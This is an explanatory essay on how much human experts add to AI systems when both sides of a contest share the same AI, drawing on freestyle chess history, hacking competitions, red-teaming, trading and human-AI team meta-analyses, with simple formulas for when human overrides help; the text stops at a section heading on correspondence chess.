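# How Long Human Experts Still Matter When Both Sides of a Contest Use AI

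## What counts as a human edge when both sides have the same AI?

The human edge is how much better a person working with an AI system does than the same system working alone, given equal time and computing power. The term applies to contests such as chess games, hacking competitions, attempts to break an AI model's safeguards, and trading in financial markets. In these fields, people first competed on their own skill, then with help from software, and now often against opponents who can buy or download the same software. When both sides have the same AI, any advantage one side has comes from something else, possibly the expert working with it.

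The edge can be positive, zero or negative. A chess grandmaster adds something by finding a move that the engine (the chess-playing program) underrates. One who approves whatever the engine proposes adds nothing, and one who swaps good moves for worse ones does harm. The edge tends to shrink as the AI improves. A person who can no longer improve on an AI's choices may also struggle to notice when those choices are wrong, which matters for human oversight.

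### Four comparisons

Researchers and journalists describe four different comparisons in much the same words.

| Comparison | Typical headline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human against AI | "AI beats the champion" | Which is stronger when they work apart |
| Human-AI team against unaided human | "AI makes professionals better" | What a person gains from the AI |
| Human-AI team against AI alone | "Human and machine outplay the machine" | What the AI gains from a person |
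| Expert with AI against novice with AI | "Specialists get more from the same tool" | What expertise adds once everyone has the AI |

When both sides have the same AI, either can let it run unattended. A person therefore gives their side an edge only if the human-AI team does better than the AI would alone. A match between a human and an AI cannot show this, because the weaker player may still know something the stronger one does not. Comparing the team with an unaided human cannot show it either, because the AI may account for the team's whole gain. Few serious competitors also work unaided where everyone has the same tools.

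Anthropic enters its AI model, Claude, in public hacking competitions to see how it ranks against human competitors. The results do not show whether any of those competitors could have raised Claude's score by working with it.

Most experiments on people working with AI use unaided humans as the baseline. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. Each paper had to report how people performed with and without the AI, but testing the AI alone was optional. Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came with such a test.

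An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), distinguishes augmentation, where the human-AI team beats the human alone, from synergy, where it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The human edge is similar to synergy but compares the team only with the AI alone. If a person alone scores 70, an AI alone scores 40 and the two together score 60, the human edge is +20, but there is no synergy because the team scores 10 points below the person alone. The two measures coincide when the AI alone is stronger than the person.

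Comparing an expert with AI to a novice with AI isolates the effect of specialist knowledge, but a gap between them does not prove that the expert improves on the AI alone. Suppose the AI alone scores 80, an expert using it scores 78, and a novice using it scores 60. The expert scores 18 points more than the novice, but the AI still does best on its own. Testing whether a specialist changes the result therefore requires both of the last two comparisons in the table.

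Studies often lack one of the groups needed to measure this edge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some with access to large language models and some with only the internet. They also had scores for the models working alone and, on four of the task sets, for experts with only the internet. These scores allow a comparison between novices with AI and experts without it, but because no experts used the models, the study cannot show how much expertise helps someone who has the same AI as everyone else.

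### Equal conditions

In a fair measurement, both sides have the same AI, time, computing power and information, and only the humans differ. Each of these conditions is harder to arrange than it sounds.

An expert typing into a chat window and an agent in a good harness do not have the same AI, even if the underlying model is identical. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, and its harness is the software that runs it, passing along its commands and returning the output. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews public hacking benchmarks and reports that, in every one, the gap between a bare model and a model in a harness was larger than the gap between successive generations of models.

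*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour hacking contest on a university campus. The 41 participants had an AI chat assistant, and twelve configurations of autonomous agents attempted the same 17 challenges in parallel. The challenges were new, so people and models were unlikely to have seen the solutions before. But the people worked through a chat assistant while the agents had their own harnesses, and the more advanced agents ran for only about a fifth of the cumulative time. Any difference in score therefore mixes the effect of the human with the effects of software and time.

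Confounding of this kind is worse when the tests take place months apart. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent hacking challenges that RAND, the American research institute, had earlier given to novices and technical users with chatbots. The agent worked with little human guidance and ran on newer models than the August 2025 ones the people had used. Because the model, the harness and the human role all changed, the comparison shows how far the technology moved but shows little about what the people had contributed.

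Computing power can decide a contest that looks like a test of skill. In freestyle chess, players may use computers. Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that one entrant's engine ran on 32 processors, while other high-end systems had four or eight. In hacking contests, the equivalent is the budget for tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Debono (2026), writing for the security firm OtterSec in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues that rankings in hacking-puzzle contests increasingly measure that budget.

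A person also needs time to read the AI's output, and an opposing AI can act during that time. If a trader profits from a conversation that nobody passed on to the AI, the profit comes from access to information the AI lacked, and it may disappear once someone types up the conversation.

The label "AI alone" also needs checking, because people may still have helped. *CAI* (2025) describes a hacking agent that its developers entered in an "AI vs Human" contest in a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision". Such supervision could mean restarting a frozen program, which takes no expertise, or deciding which puzzle to abandon, which may take a good deal. Sperisen and colleagues also stepped in during their tests, but only to get round processes that had hung.

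### What a person can contribute

The most visible human role is the override, in which a person replaces the AI's choice with their own. For example, a chess player overrides the engine by rejecting its top-ranked move and playing another.

Steering is looser because the person sets direction, priorities or resources and leaves the individual moves to the AI. The person might tell an engine to spend the next ten minutes on one line of play, or pull an agent off a puzzle where it is making no progress. Tang and colleagues propose this kind of arrangement for hacking, in which the agent does most of the work by itself and people supply "sparse steering and verification".

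People also do work before the contest starts. Chess players compile libraries of openings, and hackers collect scripts they expect to need. People also build the system by choosing the models and writing the harness around them. In king-of-the-hill hacking contests this is most of the human job because, as Debono explains, teams typically submit a bot or a strategy, and the organisers' machines repeatedly run the submissions against each other.

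Finally, people set goals. Someone decides whether a draw is good enough, or how much money a fund may lose before it stops trading.

"AI alone" means a system that gets no human help after the contest starts, so it already includes whatever people did to prepare and build it. The human edge can therefore be zero even if people contributed a lot the week before. Goal-setting may not show up in the score at all, because the score measures performance against a goal that is already set.

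### Putting a number on the edge

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which take their name from Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised them. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one side's rating is higher by d, its expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and the formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a lead of 35 rating points, d/400 is 0.0875, 10 to the power −0.0875 is about 0.82, and the expected score is 1/1.82, or about 55%. The stronger side can then expect about 55 points from 100 games. That could mean 55 wins and 45 losses, or 10 wins and 90 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between them. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 76%.

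An edge of 35 points is hard to see in a short event. If no games end in draws, luck alone typically shifts the score over 100 games by about five percentage points in either direction, which is as much as the edge adds to the expected score. It takes around 400 games to halve that noise. Frequent draws reduce it, so the same edge can show up in fewer games.

Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players who produced them. If engines have played only other engines, and human-AI teams have played only other teams, the two groups have to play each other before the difference between their ratings can measure the human edge.

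### How the contests work

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during the game. The German chess-software company ChessBase, in *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005), invited entrants to use engines and opening books, play in teams, and telephone the champions Anand or Karpov if they knew them. The main tournament allowed 60 minutes per side plus 15 seconds a move. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight events in this series between 2005 and 2008, the slowest with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Playchess, the server that hosted the games, called a human and a machine playing together a "centaur". Some entrants in the series ran computers with no human intervention, according to ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main freestyle tournament*. Centaurs and AI alone therefore competed in the same events. Measuring the human edge requires this comparison,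 but the entrants did not have equal hardware.

Correspondence chess is far slower. Under the 2026 rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), the standard allowance for games on its server is 50 days for every ten moves. Players must decide their own moves, but they may first consult engines, books, databases and endgame tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. They may not discuss a live position with anyone except team-mates in a team event. Every rated event must allow computers. Because the player has to make the decision, an AI cannot compete alone, but the format can show whether some people get more out of engines than others.

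A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which teams search for flags, hidden strings of text that prove a successful break-in. In the Jeopardy format, every team gets the same set of puzzles, in categories such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Harder puzzles earn more points, the highest total wins, and speed commonly breaks ties. Teams do not attack each other, and each puzzle is either solved or not, so once several teams can solve nearly everything, their point totals barely differ.

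The attack-defence format, which the community site CTFtime lists as the other basic type, adds live opponents. Each team runs its own copy of the same flawed services, which it repairs while trying to steal flags from the other teams' copies. In each short scoring round, a team's points depend on the flags it takes and on whether its services still work, so it loses points if it switches a service off to protect it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, considers this format better suited to professional training and Jeopardy better suited to non-professionals. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 attack-defence matches between AI teams without people, in which the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, attacked and defended. To measure a human edge, the organisers would have to add people to some of the teams and leave the others unchanged.

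Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. When the system is an AI model, attackers write prompts meant to make it do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. The attackers may be people, other AI models that generate and refine prompts, or people directing such models. Testers count how often the attacks succeed. They also count the distinct weaknesses exposed, because a thousand variations on one trick may reveal only one flaw. The human edge in red-teaming is the weaknesses that people find with an automated attacker that it would have missed alone in the same number of attempts.

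Trading has no referee and no common starting point. Investment funds try to earn more than the market for a given level of risk, and a strategy usually pays less as competitors copy it. At discretionary funds, people choose the daily trades, often after consulting models. At systematic funds, people write the rules or train the models that determine the trades. They also choose the data, set risk limits and can switch the program off, so a systematic fund is not quite AI alone. A gap in returns between the two kinds of fund mostly reflects whether people do better by picking trades or by designing the system that picks them, but this is a rough comparison because rival funds also differ in their data, computing power and costs.

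## Why does a human's contribution shrink as the AI improves?

A person can improve an AI's results by catching its errors, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch, and the person's own mistakes do not become rarer. At some point the harm from those mistakes can outweigh the benefit of the remaining corrections, and the human edge turns negative.

### When overriding the AI pays

Suppose an AI makes many similar decisions and a person reviews every one. The AI errs on a share e of them. The person corrects a share h of those errors, gaining g each time, and replaces a share f of the good choices with worse ones, losing c each time. The average net gain per decision is

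net gain = e·h·g − (1 − e)·f·c

Take a person who catches half of the errors (h = 0.5) and spoils one good choice in ten (f = 0.1), with g and c both equal to 1. If the AI errs 20% of the time, corrections bring in 0.10 per decision and bad overrides cost 0.08, so the person adds 0.02. If the AI improves until it errs only 5% of the time, corrections bring in 0.025 and bad overrides cost 0.095. The person now subtracts 0.07, with exactly the same skill as before. The two terms balance at

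e = f·c / (h·g + f·c)

which here is 1/6, or about 17%.

A more careful reviewer remains useful for longer. With h still at 0.5, someone reviewing an AI with a 5% error rate helps only if they spoil fewer than about one in 38 of its good choices. At a 1% error rate, the limit is about one in 200. Even a reviewer who never spoils a good choice can add at most e·g, which approaches zero as e does. If a correction gains ten times as much as a bad override loses, the person in the example keeps helping until the AI's error rate falls to about 2%.

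Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result. They assume that the AI is the more accurate partner and that the final decision follows the shared answer whenever person and AI agree. The team then beats the AI only if good overrides outnumber bad ones. They also counted both kinds in seven medical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. Their counts for two of the studies give these values:

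| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 20% | 27% |
| Share of AI errors corrected (h) | 66% | 42% |
| Share of good choices spoiled (f) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Team's accuracy minus the AI's | −3 points | +7 points |
| Error rate at which people stop helping | 23% | 12% |

The radiologists caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they rejected so many correct answers that the AI would have done better alone. If h and f stay constant as the AI improves, as the last row assumes, the endoscopists would stop helping once the AI's error rate fell below about 12%. The knee study used a simulated AI and the endoscopy study a real one, so differences between the two columns may not come from the doctors alone. The wider pattern still fits the formula. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the team did worse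 than the AI. In the three where the team beat both partners, the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI.

Outside the laboratory, bail judges in one US city could override an algorithm that recommended which defendants to release before trial. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same share of defendants, and the other 10% did better. In the full study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on facts the algorithm did not consider, such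 as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

The formula treats h as fixed, but people may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a mock AI that drew a box around its answer. Some errors were easy to spot because the box surrounded the wrong letter. When the AI was right only half the time, people caught nearly all of these errors. They caught a significantly smaller share when it was right 95% of the time, although each person in that group saw only two such errors. A follow-up experiment showed the same downward trend, but it was not statistically significant.

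People searching for rare targets show a similar weakness. In one condition of the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of the items were targets, and individuals missed more than half of those targets. Pooling more people's answers did not help in that condition, because most people made the same mistake. If h in the earlier example fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the break-even error rate would rise from 17% to 25%, so the person would stop helping sooner.

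### Why a small edge can still decide a contest

An edge that barely improves on the AI can still win if the opponent has the same AI. As a rough model, write each side's strength in Elo points as the sum of three parts: A for the AI, H for what the human adds, and R for resources such as computing power. The difference between the sides is

(A + H₁ + R₁) − (A + H₂ + R₂) = (H₁ − H₂) + (R₁ − R₂)

When both sides use the same AI, its strength cancels out, however great it is. Suppose two sides run the same engine on the same hardware, and one also has an expert who adds 35 rating points. The expert raises that side's expected score from 50% to 55%, even though 35 points is tiny compared with the gap between a modern engine and an unaided human.

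H can also be negative, meaning that the expert makes the engine play worse. If this happens on both sides, the side whose expert interferes less has the advantage, and either side would do even better by letting its engine play alone.

Luck can hide an edge as small as 35 points. If no games are drawn, the side with the expert wins only about half of ten-game matches and about 82% of 100-game matches. Greater resources can also outweigh the expert's contribution. If the opponent's extra processors are worth 50 points, the side with the expert is 15 points behind and should expect to score about 48%.

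The three parts don't simply add up, because the human's contribution (H) depends on the AI's strength (A). A stronger AI leaves less for the expert to correct, and extra computing time may let an engine find the move the expert would have suggested. When both sides use the same AI tools, each remaining point of human advantage is therefore more valuable, but sharing the tools doesn't stop that advantage from shrinking.

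### How draws limit what skill can earn

Suppose 98% of games end in draws and one side wins every game that does not. Out of 100 games, that side gets 49 points from the draws and 2 from the wins, a score of only 51%. To convert an expected score s into a rating lead d, the Elo formula can be turned round:

d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 51% corresponds to a lead of about 7 points. The same calculation for other draw rates shows how quickly the limit falls:

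| Games that end in draws | Best possible score | Largest possible Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

If 98% of games are draws, all ten games of a match will be drawn about 82% of the time, so even a player who never loses will usually tie the match.

Draws also change the values in the override formula. If the engine's second-best move would still have held the draw, correcting it gains nothing, so g falls towards zero. But c may not fall, because a human blunder can still lose the game. Correspondence chess comes closest to this case. Puzzle contests have a similar limit, because an expert cannot add to the score once the AI solves every puzzle. Organisers can raise that limit by setting harder puzzles, which may make the expert useful again.

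### Knowing when the AI is wrong

A weaker partner can still help a stronger one if the two make different mistakes, but it is hard to tell which of them is right in each case.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) tested this in chess with a simulated human-AI team. The team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, decided between them. A manager that knew the partners' strengths helped the team more than one that knew more chess. When Maia and Leela were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a conventional engine. The team scored 48 to 50% with a strong chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager that was never taught the rules of chess but had learned from game results which partner to trust in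 which positions.

The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and left Maia unchanged, and the team's advantage shrank. At the two largest gaps in strength, neither manager could make the team better than Leela alone. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the opponent would reply, still improved the result by choosing Maia's moves in a small number of important positions. Neither of the other managers could identify those positions without that foresight. The experiment involved no people, and a real expert can study a position or question the engine in ways that Maia cannot.

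*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains the same problem in terms of information. In its model, the person and the AI each see some of the clues to the right answer, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who knew this overlap exactly could always improve on the AI, however capable it became. But people often treat a second opinion as independent confirmation, and so count the shared clues twice. Once the AI passes a certain level of ability, it does better alone than with a person who makes this mistake.

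The point at which the person stops helping depends heavily on the overlap. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the person's information is as precise as the background knowledge available to everyone. With an overlap of 20%, the formula implies that the person keeps improving on the AI until the AI's information is about 3.1 times as precise as their own. With an overlap of 67%, they stop helping when it is only 1.1 times as precise. Above 75%, they stop helping while the AI's information is still less precise than theirs. An expert with private information should therefore remain useful for longer than one who studies the same material as the AI.

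Shared mistakes can also prevent a team from outperforming its better member. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, studied rules that combine the person's and the AI's answers and confidence levels. In their model, no such rule beats the better partner once the partners' errors are strongly enough correlated. The result does not cover conversations in which the person and the AI arrive at an answer that neither had before.

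Working with an AI can make a person's errors correlate with the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Expertise gave some protection, but many experts who could read a mammogram correctly still accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

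People can add something even to strong AI systems when the two make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors. The best results came from combining several people with several models, so they do not show how much a single expert would add.

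An AI also makes the person's job easier when its confidence shows which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence tracked their accuracy. The better it did, the more often the human-AI team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. Progress in AI therefore need not shrink the human's contribution at every step. A model that becomes better at flagging its uncertainty, but no more accurate, gives the expert better information about when to trust it.

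### Limits of speed and attention

So far the person has reviewed every decision. Suppose instead that an AI makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a person has time to check 50. At a 20% error rate, the reviewer in the first example adds 0.02 per decision checked, but only 0.001 averaged over all 1,000. It helps to check the decisions the AI is most likely to get wrong, but that again requires knowing which ones they are. In live cyber contests, checking also takes time that the opponent can use.

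As the AI improves, people can have good reason to pay less attention to each task. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to put into each project. With a better AI, the worker should do less on each project and take on more of them. Total output rises as the AI improves if the worker judges it correctly, and rises more slowly if the worker underrates it. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, so over some range a stronger AI leads to worse results. This reason for withdrawing effort applies most strongly to funds and security teams with many tasks at once, because in a contest with only one game, the time saved may have no other use.

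Reviewers who are paid for accuracy may also become less attentive as the AI improves, because their effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. If the AI errs on 20 cases in 100, a careful reviewer has 20 chances to earn a reward. If it errs on only one, the reward per catch has to be about 20 times as large to justify the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Competitors who play for pride or prizes may be less affected than paid reviewers.

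Over longer periods, skill may decline as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases where they are most needed. In the override formula, h would then fall even if the person's attention did not.

### What the experiments have found

The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the preprint of a meta-analysis that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2024. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, which appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

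On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). The result depended strongly on which partner was better:

| Stronger partner when working alone | Team compared with that partner |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

The human edge was therefore clearly negative where the AI was stronger. The edge over the AI must have been larger than +0.46 where the human was stronger, because the AI was the weaker partner in those cases.

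In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, people received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. Alone, people were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% and 90%. The human edge, meaning their accuracy with the AI minus the AI's accuracy alone, was therefore −4 points on the reviews and +17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, when an AI overtakes its human partner, that partner probably also cannot recognise its errors.

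Teams did worse than the better partner alone when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better when they produced open-ended work such as text or images (g = 0.19). The second estimate came from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero. Choosing a chess move resembles the first kind of task, and writing an attack on a piece of software is closer to the second. On its own, this difference is weak evidence that the human edge will last longer in hacking than in chess.

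These experiments differ from contests in important ways. Most used older AI systems that classified or predicted, and most had no opponent who could look for the AI's weaknesses. In more than 95% of the teams, the human had the final say. The average loss may also be due to the earliest experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

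Newer studies have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, covered only generative AI and drew on an almost entirely different set of papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. Because the better partner was sometimes the human, these losses may overstate how far teams fell short of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and a second AI model matched 83% of the inclusion decisions in a sample.

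The follow-up also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which most of the earlier experiments did not try. This arrangement was not assigned at random across studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. The evidence is more encouraging when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested more than 1,500 people in such pairings, and every type of team did better than either partner alone. Explaining the AI's advice added little benefit, because explanations made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong.

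Practice may change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the first meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Teams tended to do better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out, and with that feedback, explanations were associated with gains instead of losses. Chess players and competitive hackers get such feedback after every event, often for years. As AI improves, practised specialists may therefore be able to help it for longer than the average participant in these experiments could.

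## How long did human help matter in chess and Go?

People were probably still improving chess engines' results in 2014, seventeen years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match. The evidence since then is thinner, because top-level games between players with engines now nearly always end in draws, and there seems to have been no match between an expert with an engine and the same engine alone on equal hardware. In Go, a person who knew one particular trick could still beat a top program from the end of 2023.

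### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, he describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, where he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running chess software beside the board. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With them, the match ended 3–3. He thinks the software cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove it, and no engine played alone, so the match could not show what either man added to his software.

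Freestyle chess put human-AI teams and unattended engines in the same event. At the first tournament of the main series, PAL/CSS, in June 2005, two Hydra supercomputers with 16 and 32 processors failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four entrants left, ChessBase tentatively concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

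Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the event using three everyday computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600.

Kasparov concluded from this that, in general, weak players with a good process for using their machines were better than a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, better than strong players with a worse process.

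### Can one tournament support Kasparov's claim?

The final consisted of one win and three draws. If two teams are equal and half their games end in draws, each has about a 36% chance of winning a four-game match outright. The amateurs also came close to being eliminated earlier. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they recall one game in which they were "on the edge of defeat, probably even lost".

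Their account also makes it harder to say what the "process" was. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared different engines' evaluations. But Stephen had played hundreds of practice games against engines in the opening that produced their only win of the final. The key move, a pawn push on move 16, came from a correspondence game he had found months before. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov had used about six. Later in the game they rejected the move that almost all their engines ranked first, because they wanted to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. They were weak players by tournament standards, but they knew this opening and how their engines played very well.

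Later events give the claim some support. Cramton entered the eighth event, in 2008, under another name and qualified for the final in eighth place. Anson Williams of England won the seventh event in 2007 and led the team that won a much longer tournament in 2014. A reader commenting on a ChessBase interview described Williams as a 1600-rated player. If that is right, skill at using engines was real and repeatable and did not depend on being a strong player.

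The other half of the claim, that such teams beat strong computers, held up less reliably. In the qualifying stage of the sixth event, in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first of 112 entrants, ChessBase reported. It had far more computing power than its rivals, and a good process did not make up for the difference. Because of that advantage, the result doesn't show that human help had become worthless.

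### How good were the moves?

Tournament results depend on pairings, hardware and luck. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, therefore compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to judge the moves in games from all eight PAL/CSS events, from computer championships and from CEGT, a series of long test matches between engines. The full data set has 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka instead, which may have favoured the many freestyle teams that had played with Rybka.

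Regan ranked performances from 2005 to 2008 in a single list, 850 of them freestyle and 849 by engines alone. If the two groups were equally good, each should fill about half of the top places.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for freestyle teams |
|---|---|---|
| Move-matching | How often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move | 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50, 85 of the top 100 |
| Raw error | Average loss per move, by Stockfish's evaluation | Just short of parity |
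| Scaled error | The same, with errors counting for less when one side is well ahead | Just short of parity |

The freestyle teams kept their lead on move-matching even when Regan added engines from the following five years. Oddly, they did not also lead on error. They may have found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it, as one would expect if people usually helped the engine but occasionally overruled it badly. But the rankings cover only the best performances on each measure, so they cannot confirm this.

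The engines also had more time. Regan traces the freestyle teams' worse error scores to the CEGT games, in which each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle players had at most 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 30 seconds a move. All three results are therefore compatible with a small human edge at equal time. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it could mark a deep idea as an error because it had not searched far enough to find its benefit.

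### The 2014 match-up between teams and engines

The best direct comparison comes from a tournament in which 30 invited players met each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, entrants could choose to play as a human-AI team or let an engine play by itself from a prepared opening book. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gave the results of the 96 games between teams and unattended engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds:

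| Engine playing alone | Games | Team wins | Draws | Team losses | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The teams played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games, and correcting for that lowers the lead to about 31 points. Even without the correction, the margin of error includes a lead of zero.

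The entrants also used different hardware. Cryptic, a private engine, ran on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, while most entrants used four or six. The teams only broke even against Cryptic. Some teams had advantages of their own, such as several computers or several helpers. The comparison therefore suggests a modest human edge but doesn't separate it from the effects of these differences.

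Of the teams' 24 wins, 20 came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. Teams could also compare engines that disagreed and aim for positions that an opponent's engine was known to handle badly. But the unattended engines lost no time operating the software, kept calculating while their opponents thought, and did not enter the wrong move by accident.

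In one game from the event, a player had a winning queen check but exchanged queens instead, because he trusted several engines that scored the check as a draw. His opponent had seen the danger during the game because the engine Komodo was analyzing the check on his screen. In Nickel's later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight sign that the check was good, and Stockfish took three minutes. Comparing engines could have revealed the win, but the player had "too much faith in the engines".

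Accidents also affected the standings. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which a mouse slip, software bug or similar blunder clearly changed the result, and ten more in which one may have. After he removed these games, the top two finishers were only 20 to 30 Elo points ahead of the third. Williams and his helpers won the tournament, but a large team was evidently not essential to doing well, since the runner-up, Alvin Alcala, competed "all by himself" (Ang 2014, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*).

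According to a Business Insider article on the decline of human-AI teams in chess, the economist Tyler Cowen thought that teams generally beat engines over 90-minute games as of 2008, but that this was becoming less true.

A match in July 2014 tests that view only imperfectly, because the two sides had different engines. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes how the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played with a 2008 version of Rybka against Stockfish 5, which was rated about 240 points higher. That gap gives the weaker engine an expected score of only 20%, so Naroditsky's losses in the first two games are unsurprising.

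The games are more useful as a record of how a strong player uses an engine. In the first, Naroditsky "blindly followed" a Rybka suggestion that lost a pawn, and later rejected a Rybka move that he afterwards judged correct. In the second, he overruled Rybka successfully and reached a blocked position that looked like a draw. Then, tired after about 55 moves, he didn't let Rybka finish its analysis, played a move it had only briefly ranked first, and lost. He thought he would never have played that move if he had considered the position himself.

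### Correspondence chess after neural networks

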